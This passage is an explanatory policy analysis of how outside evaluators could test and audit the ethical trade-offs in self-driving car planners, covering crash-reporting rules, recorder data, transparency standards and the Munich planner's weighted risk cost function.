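Legal rules can be written almost as tests. Hölzer explains that UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, sets three conditions for swerving to avoid an imminent collision. Swerving must be at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking. It must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and it must not force a vehicle in the next lane to slow down more than it can manage.

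An evaluator can use dummies on a test track to check for a second collision. To check "unmanageably", the evaluator needs a number, such as a maximum deceleration for the other vehicle. The comparison with braking is the hardest to check because it depends on an estimate of what would have happened if the car had braked, which may come from the manufacturer's own model.

The table applies the same method to three common principles. No code sets out these exact requirements.

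| Principle | Measurable requirement | Evidence that would settle it | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighing by personal characteristics | In an unavoidable collision, changing only a person's recorded age, gender or physical condition never changes the chosen trajectory | The planner's full list of inputs; paired simulations that differ in one characteristic; a search for inputs that stand in for it | Which characteristics count; when a collision becomes unavoidable; how much difference in detection to tolerate |
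| Protection of vulnerable road users | The car keeps a set gap and speed near them in a set share of encounters, and injures no group more often than careful human drivers do | Independent measurements of passing distance; near misses and injuries per kilometre, split by type of road user | The size of the gap; how much delay is acceptable; whether groups should face equal risk or see equal improvement |
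| No intolerable risk | The estimated risk to any one person stays below a published limit, and the car slows or stops if no trajectory meets it | Logged risk estimates; a comparison of those estimates with what later happened; tests in which every option is dangerous | The limit itself; whether it applies to one manoeuvre or a whole year; how to compare injuries of different severity |

The choice between requiring equal risk and requiring equal improvement can affect whether a fleet passes. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Compared with human drivers, Waymo claims 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists. On those figures, the fleet would pass a test that forbids any increase in risk to either group, but fail one that requires every group to benefit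 in the same proportion. The percentages don't show whether it gives pedestrians and cyclists "the same level of protection", as Bonnefon and colleagues recommend, because that also depends on how much risk each group faced to begin with.

The ban on intolerable risk protects people whose high risk would not show up in an average. A fleet could halve total injuries and still put a few people in serious danger, such as those who cycle daily on a narrow road the cars use. A limit on the risk of each manoeuvre might not protect them. If each pass carries at most a 1 in 10 million chance of hitting a cyclist, and the cars pass her ten times a day on 250 days a year, her annual risk of being hit could reach 1 in 4,000, which an evaluator who checked only single manoeuvres would miss.

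A car could also meet the limit by underestimating risk, so the evaluator has to compare the software's estimates with outcomes. If the software rated the risk of collision at 1 in 10,000 for each of a million passes, there should be about 100 collisions. For risks as small as 1 in 10 million, collisions are too rare for this check to work quickly, and the evaluator has to use near misses as an imperfect substitute.

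### Why removing age from the software is not enough

A manufacturer could probably satisfy the ban on weighing personal characteristics without trying. Hölzer notes that current systems can't reliably detect age, gender or social status, and can't always count the people in front of them. A planner that doesn't receive this information can't weigh it, but the car may still put some people at greater risk than others.

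He traces unequal treatment to three sources. Sensors have more trouble with small objects, which puts children at a disadvantage. Training data may contain too few people from some groups. Developers may also optimise the software for average performance without checking it separately for people of different sizes or skin tones, so they can miss differences between groups.

Here is an invented example of the sensor problem. A car travelling at 50 km/h takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. It needs about 21 metres to stop. It can detect an adult in the road from 25 metres away, but a small child in the same place only from 18 metres.

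- For the adult, the car stops with about 4 metres to spare.
- For the child, it covers 6.9 metres before the brakes act and has 11.1 metres left. Its speed on impact is √(13.9² − 2 × 7 × 11.1) ≈ 6 metres per second, or about 22 km/h.

The planner has no variable for age and treated both people identically. It would also pass a paired simulation if the evaluator changed only the person's age and gave the planner the same detected object each time. To find the problem, the evaluator has to test the whole car, including its sensors, with figures of different sizes.

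Leaving out age can create unequal risk. The car's planning software needs to estimate the harm a collision would cause. Suppose an impact gives a typical adult a 10% chance of serious injury and a frail 80-year-old a 20% chance. If the software uses 10% for everyone, it underestimates the older person's risk by half and may pass her faster or closer than it should. Correcting the estimate would give her equal protection, but the software would have to use her age to do it.

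Rule 9 applies to accidents that the car can't avoid, while under principle 7 of the British draft, cars should be considerate around children and older adults in general. A car could comply with both by taking extra care near a child in ordinary traffic and ignoring age once a crash is inevitable. However, a planner that uses one cost function throughout has no natural point to switch. Regulators would have to define one, perhaps as the moment when no available trajectory avoids a collision. Alternatively, the car could take the same extra care around everyone on foot, though journeys would take somewhat longer.

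The ban also mustn't prevent evaluators from using personal characteristics in their tests. Without labels for age, skin tone or wheelchair use in the test data, nobody can calculate whether the car fails to detect some groups more often than others. Respondents to the British government's call for evidence asked whether cars would recognise wheelchair users, people with guide dogs and people who move in unusual ways, and pointed out that developers don't test their systems on dummies of diverse appearance or behaviour. Of the 59 who answered the relevant question, 85% wanted a principle on equality and fairness. None of the 80 responses came from a disability group.

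Better equipment and data can narrow these gaps, but Hölzer doubts they can always close them. He argues that policymakers must decide how much unequal treatment to accept, given the technical limits. This seems right, although a manufacturer has an interest in blaming a gap on technical limits when a better sensor would reduce it. An evaluator should ask what the better sensor costs and what difference it made in trials.

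### Who should choose the weights

If no one else chooses the weights, developers do, and some of them are uncomfortable with that. For *Bearing the weight*, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2024) interviewed 24 experts in Switzerland, most of them directly involved in developing automated vehicles. Twelve agreed that they or other engineers would carry some moral responsibility for how the cars were programmed, while five said that they personally carried none. One of those five explained that their team audited things and didn't produce them.

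When the researchers asked the experts about their own moral views, eleven traced them to their upbringing, often to religion or their parents. Only one had actively considered the grounds for them. Many said their personal morality shouldn't guide the car's motion planning. They wanted a clear, simple ethical framework from outside, and Milford and colleagues suggest that industry or government could lead its development. The sample was small and confined to one country, so it can't show how common these views are among developers elsewhere. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that engineers want to keep these decisions for themselves.

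Leaving the choice to the car's user would be worse. A passenger who gives more weight to her own safety shifts risk onto cyclists who never agreed to it, and the survey by Chan and colleagues found that people rate errors differently depending on whether they imagine themselves inside or outside the car. Rule 9 also forbids those who create the risk from sacrificing people who are not involved. Users can reasonably choose a gentler ride or a slower route, as long as the setting doesn't increase the danger to anyone else.

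Experts can give the question more thought, but the choice of experts affects whose interests are represented. The German commission had 14 members, including a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research and the president of Germany's automobile club. It also included the chairman of the federation of consumer organisations, but nobody listed as representing cyclists or pedestrians.

Researchers have also disagreed about the Munich planner, which combines several ethical principles in a single cost function. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) briefly criticized it in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. In their 2025 book, *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, they develop their position at greater length and argue that the public should have a say.

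As Hölzer describes Kirchmair and Paulo's method, a policy gains support the more it matches public preferences and the better it fits serious moral theories, and human rights break ties. Their main example is age. The Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million answers to crash dilemmas, found a strong preference for saving the young. In a smaller study by Bigman and Gray, which also let people choose equal treatment, 61.1% did so. Moral theories also conflict. A utilitarian might favour the young because they have more years left, while a Kantian would reject the distinction. Under this method, the right to equality then breaks the tie, so the car should ignore age.

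The options a survey offers can change its result. In Bigman and Gray's study, 79.7% of participants favoured people of high social status when equal treatment was not an option, but 12.7% did when it was. Anyone who sets weights from public opinion should therefore publish the survey questions along with the results.

Hölzer welcomes the inclusion of public opinion but finds several problems. The book treats the preference for saving the larger group as perhaps its most important finding, and reports that 81.6% of Bigman and Gray's participants held it even when they could choose equal treatment. Hölzer believes the book has the figures reversed. On his reading of the study's supplementary data, 81.6% preferred equal treatment and 17.9% preferred to save more lives. If he is right, the book loses a central piece of its evidence. He also objects that the method doesn't explain how to balance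 preferences against theories, and that human rights can rule out some policies without identifying the best of the rest.

His own proposal is that cars facing a crash should brake by default and not swerve, because swerving adds risks that the system can't predict well. Outside evaluators could check this rule far more easily than a calculation about whom to hit. The system would still need weights, though, to set the car's speed and its distance from the cyclist before any emergency.

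Legislators have the strongest claim to settle the limits, since voters can remove them and their decisions bind every manufacturer. Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021) conclude in *AI4People*, guidelines for the car industry, that policymakers should decide which fundamental rights take priority when they conflict, after consulting those affected. The same people can write such guidance and design the planners. Lütge sat on the German commission, and Poszler also worked on the Munich planner. They bring technical knowledge to the guidance, but their overlapping roles are a reason to have someone else review it.

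A parliament can't sensibly vote on every weight, because engineers may change them with each software update and most have no meaning outside one planner. Kirchmair and Paulo also want the law to leave manufacturers room to find good technical solutions. Parliament could instead set limits that apply to any design, such as requiring that an injury to a cyclist never count for less than the same injury to a passenger, or capping the annual risk to any one person. Manufacturers would choose the remaining values and record who approved them and why. If an update then reduced the weight on cyclists' injuries from twice that of passengers' to the legal minimum, the company would have broken no rule, but the regulator could ask whoever approved the change to explain it.

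## Getting access to documents, logs and code

A legal limit on the weights in a planner is useful only if someone outside the company can check those weights. What outsiders can check depends on their access, which could range from watching the car on the street to reading its source code.

### What to ask for

The levels of access below are listed roughly in order of how willing companies are to grant them, starting with the most willing. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

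| Level of access | What to request | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | The areas and hours in which the cars run; permission to film and measure them | How much room the cars leave cyclists, and whether it differs between districts | Whether a narrow gap was a trade-off or a detection error |
| Crash reports | Every crash, with the type of road user, the software version and who or what was driving; distance driven in each area | Whom the fleet injures, and how often | Near misses; why the car chose its path |
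| Design documents and safety case | Hazard analyses; thresholds and weights, with reasons; options the team turned down; who approved each change | What the company meant the car to do, whether it noticed a trade-off, and who accepted it | Whether the software on the road matches the documents |
| Decision logs | Timed detections, predictions, candidate trajectories and scores, for crashes and for a random sample of ordinary trips | What the car gave up, and for whom, in one encounter; whether an explanation is faithful | What the car would have done if the cyclist had been a child on foot |
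| Simulator running the real planner | The released version; freedom to design scenes; a list of what the simulator simplifies | How the decision changes with the type of road user, the gap or the delay | Whether real sensors would have detected the person; why engineers chose the settings |
| Source code, network parameters and training data | Code that the evaluator can run; the parameters on the road; the make-up, origin and labels of the data | Whether the planner uses age or a stand-in for it; every written weight; which groups the data leaves out | Who chose the values and why; how often each trade-off arises in traffic |

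Evaluators need the approval records even if they have full access to the code, because the records show who accepted a trade-off. They should also choose the sample of trips for which they receive decision logs, because a company could otherwise provide only favorable ones, such as trips in which the car overtook patiently.

Outsiders can check some requirements, such as a minimum passing distance, without access to the software. But Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only give a system inputs and read its outputs will miss serious faults. With a network's parameters, an auditor can calculate which small change to an input would alter the output most, and so find rare failures that random trials would probably miss. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents, code and training data. They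 write about AI systems in general, but someone watching self-driving cars from the roadside is worse off than an auditor who can only use inputs and outputs, because she can't choose the inputs. To see how a car responds to a cyclist and an oncoming van on a wet road, she has to wait for that situation to occur.

Outsiders may have no legal right to information about how a car made a decision. Under the EU's data protection law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions about them. *Towards an Accountability Framework for AI* (Boch, Hohma and Trauth, 2022) reports that scholars disagree about whether this covers individual decisions or only how a system works in general. The right belongs to the person whose data the company processes, who might be a cyclist filmed by the car rather than its passenger. The paper also discusses the draft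 EU AI Act, which required technical documentation and record-keeping for high-risk systems, but the version adopted in 2024 mostly leaves vehicles to vehicle-approval law.

Regulators have stronger powers. NHTSA, for example, can order companies to file reports or answer specific questions. It already uses this power to collect crash reports and could presumably use it to ask how much room a car's planning software leaves cyclists.

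### The US crash-reporting order

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers automated driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A company must report a qualifying crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand.

A company has five days after learning of a crash to report it if the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or involved a vehicle striking a vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needs towing after the crash, and companies report most less serious crashes monthly.

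Two details of the order help an evaluator learn how a fleet distributes risk. The order covers any strike on a vulnerable road user, even without an injury, so a cyclist who is knocked off her bicycle and rides away should still appear in the data. It also covers crashes that the car contributed to without touching anyone. If the car swerves and another vehicle hits a cyclist, the company must report the crash even if its own car was undamaged.

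However, the order doesn't cover near misses, and an evaluator who wants an injury rate has to get the distance driven from another source. NHTSA also warns that its totals may include some crashes twice, because a crash can have more than one report.

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. They must justify each claim and give the agency an unredacted copy. NHTSA publishes everything else, on the grounds that police reports and public crash databases already make such information widely available. But those three fields are the ones an outside researcher most needs to connect a crash to a decision. Without the version, for instance, she can't tell whether an update made the cars worse.

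Until May 2026, Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems to fully redact every narrative in its crash reports, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. It then released all 17 narratives. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote operator appears to have been driving in at least two of the crashes. In one, the operator drove up a kerb and into a metal fence. Anyone studying the redacted reports could have blamed the car's planning software for the operator's decision.

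Tesla's driver-assistance reports are still less open. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* describes Tesla's reports on the two crashes, in which all three fields remained blacked out. Readers couldn't tell which of Tesla's driver-assistance systems was on.

Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that crash details should rarely, if ever, be confidential. It also objects that companies only have to report crashes they have heard about. NHTSA defines this broadly, to include news stories and unverified claims, but a company that doesn't collect crash data from its cars may learn of a crash late or never. Ford monitored the performance of its BlueCruise driver-assistance system but hadn't set up that monitoring to send crash data. It learned of one fatal crash two weeks later from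 a social media post, and of another after a month, when federal investigators contacted the company. Consumer Reports wants the reporting duty to cover any company with the technical means to find out about a crash.

Reports can also arrive late. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after finding numerous Tesla reports of crashes that had happened several months earlier or more (NHTSA, 2025). Most of the reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla told the agency that the delays were due to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The investigation is meant to establish the cause and extent of the delays and assess Tesla's remedies (Shepardson, 2025). It was still open in September 2026 (Associated Press, 2026).

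Under the current order, a violation can cost a company up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Until NHTSA reports its findings, an evaluator should treat the most recent months of Tesla's data as incomplete.

### Grading a system's transparency

Crash reports describe what happened, and their forms don't ask for the planner's reasons. IEEE 7001, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2021, sets requirements for recording reasons as well. It grades transparency from 0 (none) to 5, separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, set out the draft levels. For accident investigators, each level includes the ones before it:

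- **Level 1:** a recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident.
- **Level 2:** a timed log of sensor readings, user commands and outputs to the motors.
- **Level 3:** a log that follows an existing standard and also contains high-level decisions.
- **Level 4:** the reasons for those decisions.
- **Level 5:** tools that help investigators visualise the log.

If a car clipped a cyclist, a level 3 log would show that the car had decided to overtake, but only a level 4 log would show why.

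The levels for other audiences cover different items on the request list. Certifiers need at least a technical specification and evidence of how the maker tested the system. At higher levels, they may also need the source code, the materials to repeat the tests, and details of what any training data contains and where it came from. Lawyers and expert witnesses can expect an ethical risk assessment at level 2 and complete audit trails at level 4. The audit trails would help them find out who approved a narrower passing gap.

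A manufacturer's claim to comply with IEEE 7001 means little by itself. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, and level 1 for users requires only a manual explaining how the system behaves in different circumstances. Winfield and colleagues consider such a claim misleading and want a score for each audience.

Even a high score needs checking, because the assessment tests whether a feature exists. The standard defines transparency as honest information, but an assessor might see that a log gives a reason for every decision without noticing that some of the reasons are wrong. The drafters debated a related problem with ready-made explanations, which are easier to use than raw logs but come from software that has to interpret what happened and may introduce errors.

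### What vehicle recorders keep

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously record sensor data and the system's internal state so that investigators could find out why the system had caused an accident. Flight recorders work well partly because aviation has trusted, established investigators to read them, and a car's ethical black box would likewise need someone with the right to access its data.

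The recorders that vehicle rules describe keep much less.

| Recorder | When it saves data | What it keeps | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder, under US rules | When an air bag deploys or the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds | Speed, accelerator and brake use, seat belt and air bag status, and the force of the crash | Everything outside the car; what the software detected, predicted or considered |
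| Data storage system for automated driving, under UN Regulation 157 | When the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision | The event, the date and time, the reason for some events, and the software version | What the system detected; its planned path; why it chose that path |

US rules don't require cars to have an event data recorder, but they set the minimum data a recorder must capture if a car has one. The standard was five seconds of data before the crash, with two readings a second. In December 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule increasing this to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second, in later vehicles.

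An event data recorder may save nothing when a car hits a cyclist. Suppose a 1,800 kg car travelling at 40 km/h hits a cyclist who, with her bicycle, weighs 90 kg. If they end up moving together, the impact slows the car by 40 × 90 ÷ 1,890, or about 1.9 km/h. Hard braking could slow it by another 3.8 km/h in the same 150 milliseconds. The total of 5.7 km/h is below the threshold for saving data, even though the crash could kill the cyclist. UN Regulation 160 partly closes this gap by also requiring the recorder to trigger when a device that protects people outside the car, such as a pop-up bonnet, deploys.

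The data storage system mainly helps to establish whether the human or the driving system was driving, which matters for liability. Its data don't show how the driving system weighed a cyclist's safety. Germany's 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving also requires data on near misses and unplanned swerves. The required data include position, speed and system status.

### The trajectories a planner rejects

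None of these rules requires a car to keep the trajectories its planner rejected or their scores. Even level 4 of IEEE 7001 requires only reasons, and "a vehicle was approaching" might be enough. This is a serious omission, because a trade-off includes what the car gave up as well as what it chose.

In this invented example, a planner compares three ways to deal with a cyclist. It scores each one by adding the risk to her, three times the risk to the car's occupants, and 0.3 for each second of delay. The risks are in arbitrary units.

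| Trajectory | Risk to cyclist | Risk to occupants | Delay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1.1 m from her | 4 | 1 | 0 s | 7 |
| Pass 1.5 m from her, nearer the oncoming vehicle | 1 | 3 | 0 s | 10 |
| Wait behind her | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 s | 8 |

The car chooses the path with the lowest score and passes at 1.1 metres. If the log keeps only that path, an evaluator sees a narrow gap and an oncoming vehicle, and the choice looks reasonable. If the log keeps all three rows, she can also see that the wider pass had a lower total risk (4 instead of 5) and that waiting had the lowest.

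She can also work out the weights without seeing the code. If *c*, *p* and *d* are the weights on cyclist risk, occupant risk and delay, the rows give

4*c* + *p* = 7, *c* + 3*p* = 10, and 0.5*c* + 0.5*p* + 20*d* = 8.

The only solution is *c* = 1, *p* = 3 and *d* = 0.3. Real cost functions have more terms, and some of those terms aren't simple multiples, so she would need more rows. A planner that compares many trajectories several times a second would produce plenty of them.

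This method can't reveal an option that the planner never generated. If waiting wasn't one of the options it generated, the weight on delay wouldn't appear in the log. Some learned planners produce a single trajectory, so there are no rejected ones to log. The log also contains the planner's own estimates of risk, which may be wrong.

Storage limits shouldn't stop companies from keeping a planner's scores, because the scores take up little space. A planner that scores 200 trajectories ten times a second and summarises each in ten four-byte numbers would produce 80 kilobytes a second, or 288 megabytes an hour. Eight uncompressed two-megapixel colour cameras running at 30 frames a second would produce about 5.2 terabytes an hour, 18,000 times as much. A company could keep the scores for every trip and save the video only around crashes, near misses and a random sample of ordinary driving.

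### Objections to giving access

The strength of a trade-secret claim depends on what the evaluator has asked for. A competitor could save years of work with another company's network parameters or labelled driving data. It would gain much less from learning how much room the cars leave cyclists, which it could measure from the roadside. NHTSA makes companies mark the exact words in a narrative that they consider confidential, and an evaluator could ask them to do the same. Tesla's release of its 17 narratives suggests that companies sometimes claim more secrecy than they need, although Tesla's commercial position may also have changed.

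If a company has good reason to keep material secret, an evaluator can inspect it under a confidentiality agreement. She might work on a computer with no outside connection, run test scenarios she designed, and take away only her results. The company could check the results for trade secrets, but it shouldn't be able to veto her conclusions. She could then publish a finding, such as that the planner gives an occupant's injury three times as much weight as a cyclist's, without revealing any code.

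If the regulator publishes nothing, the public has to take its judgement on trust. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Dutch file on Tesla is sealed. Dutch cyclists can't use that file to find out how the system treats them, however thorough it is.

Privacy is a good reason to limit video, which can show faces, number plates and people's homes. Replaying a trade-off usually requires only the type, position and speed of each object, along with the scores. A log of positions can still reveal where a passenger lives, so the company should remove the start and end of each trip unless something happened there. Testing whether the car detects people of every skin tone does require images, which the evaluator can collect from volunteers.

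Security is a stronger objection to releasing a network's parameters. The calculations that help an auditor find weaknesses would also help an attacker design a sticker that makes the car overlook a pedestrian. Winfield and colleagues accept that secrecy is often a first line of defence. The security risk is a reason to keep the parameters in a secure room, but it's a poor reason to withhold the minutes of the meeting where the passing distance was set.

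Frequent software updates create a different problem, because the version an evaluator inspects may not be the one that was running when a cyclist was hurt. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose cryptographic commitments, which work like a sealed envelope. Applied to a car, the procedure would be:

1. Before releasing an update, the company combines the software, parameters and settings with a long random number. It puts them through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint.
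2. It gives the regulator the fingerprint, which doesn't reveal the software.
3. After a crash, it gives the investigator the files and the random number in confidence.
4. The investigator calculates the fingerprint again. If the company has changed even one weight, the two won't match.

A match proves that the company handed over the files it had committed to, but the car might have been running something else. Ruling that out requires the car to record the fingerprint of the software it loads, using hardware the company can't easily tamper with. Kroll and colleagues also discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a company prove that the committed software made a particular decision without revealing the software. For a large neural network, producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the network, so confidential inspection is probably more practical for now.

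A commitment also doesn't show whether an update made the car's decisions better or worse. To check this, the evaluator could keep a fixed set of 500 simulated overtakings and have the company run every new version through them before release. If a new version passes closer to the cyclist in 20 of them, she can ask the company about those decisions.

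## Checking a planner whose ethical weighing is written down

An evaluator who has a planner's code and weights can see how it weighs one person's safety against another's, recalculate its choices and look for mistakes. The most useful public example is the Munich planner, which Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich released as open-source software. They tested it only in simulation, and a commercial planner would differ in many details. But like many planners, it uses a weighted cost function, so an evaluator could find the same problems in others.

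### How the planner chooses a trajectory

The planner repeats four steps every tenth of a second, as Geisslinger (2024) explains in his doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*:

1. It generates many trajectories for the next two seconds by combining different sideways positions with different speeds, and estimates the risk that each one puts on each road user.
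2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels: physically impossible, heading for a collision, above a maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
3. It calculates a cost for every trajectory in the best level that contains any.
4. It selects the trajectory with the lowest cost.

Looking two seconds ahead is short for overtaking. A car at 50 km/h that starts 15 metres behind a cyclist riding at 20 km/h and finishes 10 metres ahead of her needs about three seconds, so the planner starts the manoeuvre before it has assessed the end. Geisslinger found that looking further ahead took more computing time without a significant improvement. Looking only one second ahead could lead the car into situations whose risks the planner had not predicted. An evaluator should therefore test complete manoeuvres as well as single decisions.

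To estimate the chance of a collision, the planner uses a neural network that predicts each road user's future position from the road layout and up to two seconds of past movement. The network gives a most likely position and a bell-shaped spread around it, and the planner calculates how much of that spread the car's outline would cover. The cost function is therefore readable, but some of its inputs come from a network that people can't interpret. Geisslinger himself writes that disclosure works only if people can interpret the software, and that black-box methods such as neural networks are unsuitable for disclosure. An evaluator would have to check this network separately by comparing its predictions with what road users then did.

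The estimate covers uncertainty about movement but not detection errors. If the sensors miss a cyclist, the planner assigns her no risk, so she has no effect on any ethical term in the formula. Part of the predicted spread for another vehicle can also fall outside the road, where that vehicle couldn't drive, which makes the planner underestimate the chance of a collision on the road.

The harm estimate starts from how abruptly a collision would change each person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, with masses *m*, speeds *v* and an angle α between their directions, the change in speed is

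Δ*v* = *m*B ÷ (*m*A + *m*B) × √(*v*A² + *v*B² − 2*v*A*v*B cos α).

In the earlier example of an 1,800 kg car hitting a cyclist at 40 km/h, the car's speed barely changes, but hers changes by about 38 km/h. The planner converts this change into a harm between 0 and 1:

harm = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*area)).

The researchers fitted the constants to US crash records, separately for people protected by a vehicle body and people without that protection. The constant *c*area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The formula gives the probability that a collision would cause an injury doctors class as serious or worse. Multiplying this by the chance of a collision gives the risk, which is the overall chance of such an injury.

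This model contains ethical choices of its own. It doesn't distinguish a death from a serious injury that heals, and *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the researchers deliberately avoided ranking death against a lifelong disability. The model also doesn't account for age, so it assigns a frail pedestrian the same harm as anyone else on foot.

Finally, the planner keeps only the highest risk that each person faces at any moment of the trajectory, so exposing a cyclist to a risk of 0.001 for two seconds counts the same as exposing her to it for a tenth of a second.

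### The maximum acceptable risk

A trajectory is valid only if its risk stays below a fixed limit. Geisslinger gives the example of a car behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the penalty for driving so slowly outweighs the risk, and the car overtakes. The car stays behind the scooter when the limit is set at 1 in 10 million, even though the planner has no written rule about scooters or safe gaps.

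The planner may exceed this limit if no trajectory complies. It then chooses among all the remaining options by risk alone, ignoring comfort and travel time. This is sensible, since a car can't stop choosing when every choice is dangerous. But the university's announcement of the planner, TUM (2023), describes an instruction not to exceed the limit, so someone who had read only the announcement could mistake the limit for a guarantee. An evaluator should ask how often the car exceeds it. In simulations of a version whose only risk term was a limit of 1 in 100,000, the risk exceeded that limit in about 3% of planning steps.

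Geisslinger also tried several limits with the full planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Total harm adds up the harm from every simulated collision.

| Maximum acceptable risk | Average risk | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3.83 in 100,000 | 15.21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.38 in 100,000 | 14.13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.62 in 100,000 | 13.32 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.46 in 100,000 | 12.00 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.48 in 100,000 | 12.73 |

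Tightening the limit reduced harm until the last step, which increased it. Geisslinger attributes this to the simulation, in which other vehicles follow fixed paths and will drive into a car that slows down. That may be right, but an evaluator can't assume that a stricter limit always makes a car safer. The limit also barely changed how harm was divided between groups, so it can't replace a rule about fairness.

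*Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023) proposes setting the risk limit by weighing risks against benefits, as regulators do with medicines, and derives a first value by comparing self-driving cars with other means of transport. Because the limit applies to each manoeuvre separately, it does not cap a cyclist's total risk over a year.

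### Four ways of counting risk

When valid trajectories are available, the planner adds up costs for risk, comfort and travel time. The risk cost combines four terms, with weights *b*, *e* and *m*:

risk cost = *b* × Bayes + *e* × equality + *m* × maximin − *b* × responsibility.

The thesis illustrates the first three terms with simple choices between two options, each affecting two people. In each case, a planner using only the term being illustrated would choose an option that many people would reject.

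| Term | Calculation | Aim | What it would choose on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | The average of all the risks | The lowest total risk | A 50% chance of the worst harm (1.0) for one person, when both could have faced a 50% chance of harm of 0.6 |
| Equality | The average difference between two risks, over all pairs | Similar risks for everyone | Certain harm of 1.0 for both people, when one could have faced a 10% chance of harm of 0.1 and the other none |
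| Maximin | The greatest harm to anyone, raised to a power | The mildest worst case, however unlikely | Certain harm of 0.6 and 0.5, when both could have faced a 50% chance of harm of 1.0 |
| Responsibility | Each risk times that person's responsibility for it, added up | Less weight on people who caused the danger | Not applicable, as this term only adjusts the Bayes term |

For the Bayes and equality terms, the planner counts two risks for each encounter, one to the other road user and one to the car's occupants. If it first added up the occupants' risks across all encounters, they would usually appear to face far more risk than anyone else, because the planner calculates the car's possible collisions with every other road user but not the collisions those road users might have with each other.

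Responsibility is a number from 0 to just under 1. To set it, the planner calculates the area that each road user could reach within the limits of physics and traffic law. If a possible collision lies outside a road user's area, the planner assigns responsibility to that person, for example to a cyclist who would have to run a red light to get there. Drivers of motor vehicles also always carry a small responsibility because their vehicles endanger others. The researchers left the exact values open.

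This is the hardest term to justify. A driver who swerves into the car's lane to avoid a child may seem at fault because the car's sensors can't see the child. The planner also can't tell a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly from one who is running for her life, another case the researchers mention. An evaluator should ask how confident the system must be that someone broke a rule before it gives that person less protection.

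### A close pass and a wide pass

An invented example shows how much the settings matter. A car can pass a cyclist closely (A) or leave more room but drive nearer to oncoming traffic (B). Nobody is to blame, so the responsibility term is zero.

| | Close pass A | Wide pass B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to occupant | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Risk to cyclist | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Greatest harm to anyone | 0.6 | 0.5 |
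| Bayes term | 0.0050 | 0.0055 |
| Equality term | 0.0080 | 0.0010 |
| Maximin term, exponent 10 | 0.0060 | 0.0010 |
| Sum with equal weights | about 0.019 | about 0.0075 |

The planner selects the close pass if it uses only the Bayes term, because that pass has a slightly lower total risk. With equal weights on all three terms, it selects the wide pass by a large margin, since the close pass leaves the cyclist with nine times the occupant's risk.

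The exponent is easy to overlook, but it can change which option the car chooses. Harm can be between 0 and 1, while risks are usually tiny because collisions are unlikely. The exponent shrinks the harm term to a similar size. With an exponent of 1, the costs would be 0.613 for A and 0.5065 for B, and harm would make up about 98% of each. Suppose the car had a third option, C, with a risk of 0.012 to each person but a greatest harm of 0.49. With an exponent of 1, C has the lowest cost, 0.502, although its total risk is more than twice B's. With an exponent of 10, C's cost is about 0.0128, which is higher than B's.

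Both calculations use three equal weights, so "equal weights" does not mean that the principles have equal influence. When setting out the formula, Geisslinger calls the exponent empirically determined but gives no value. An evaluator with only the weights couldn't reproduce the planner's decisions. She should also ask for the exponent and the typical size of each term in ordinary traffic.

### What the simulation found

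The researchers tested the planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic situations. Some came from recordings of real traffic. Others were made by hand and designed to be difficult, so the risks were higher than on real roads. The other road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did. Because only the car could act to avoid a crash, the researchers could not properly test the responsibility term.

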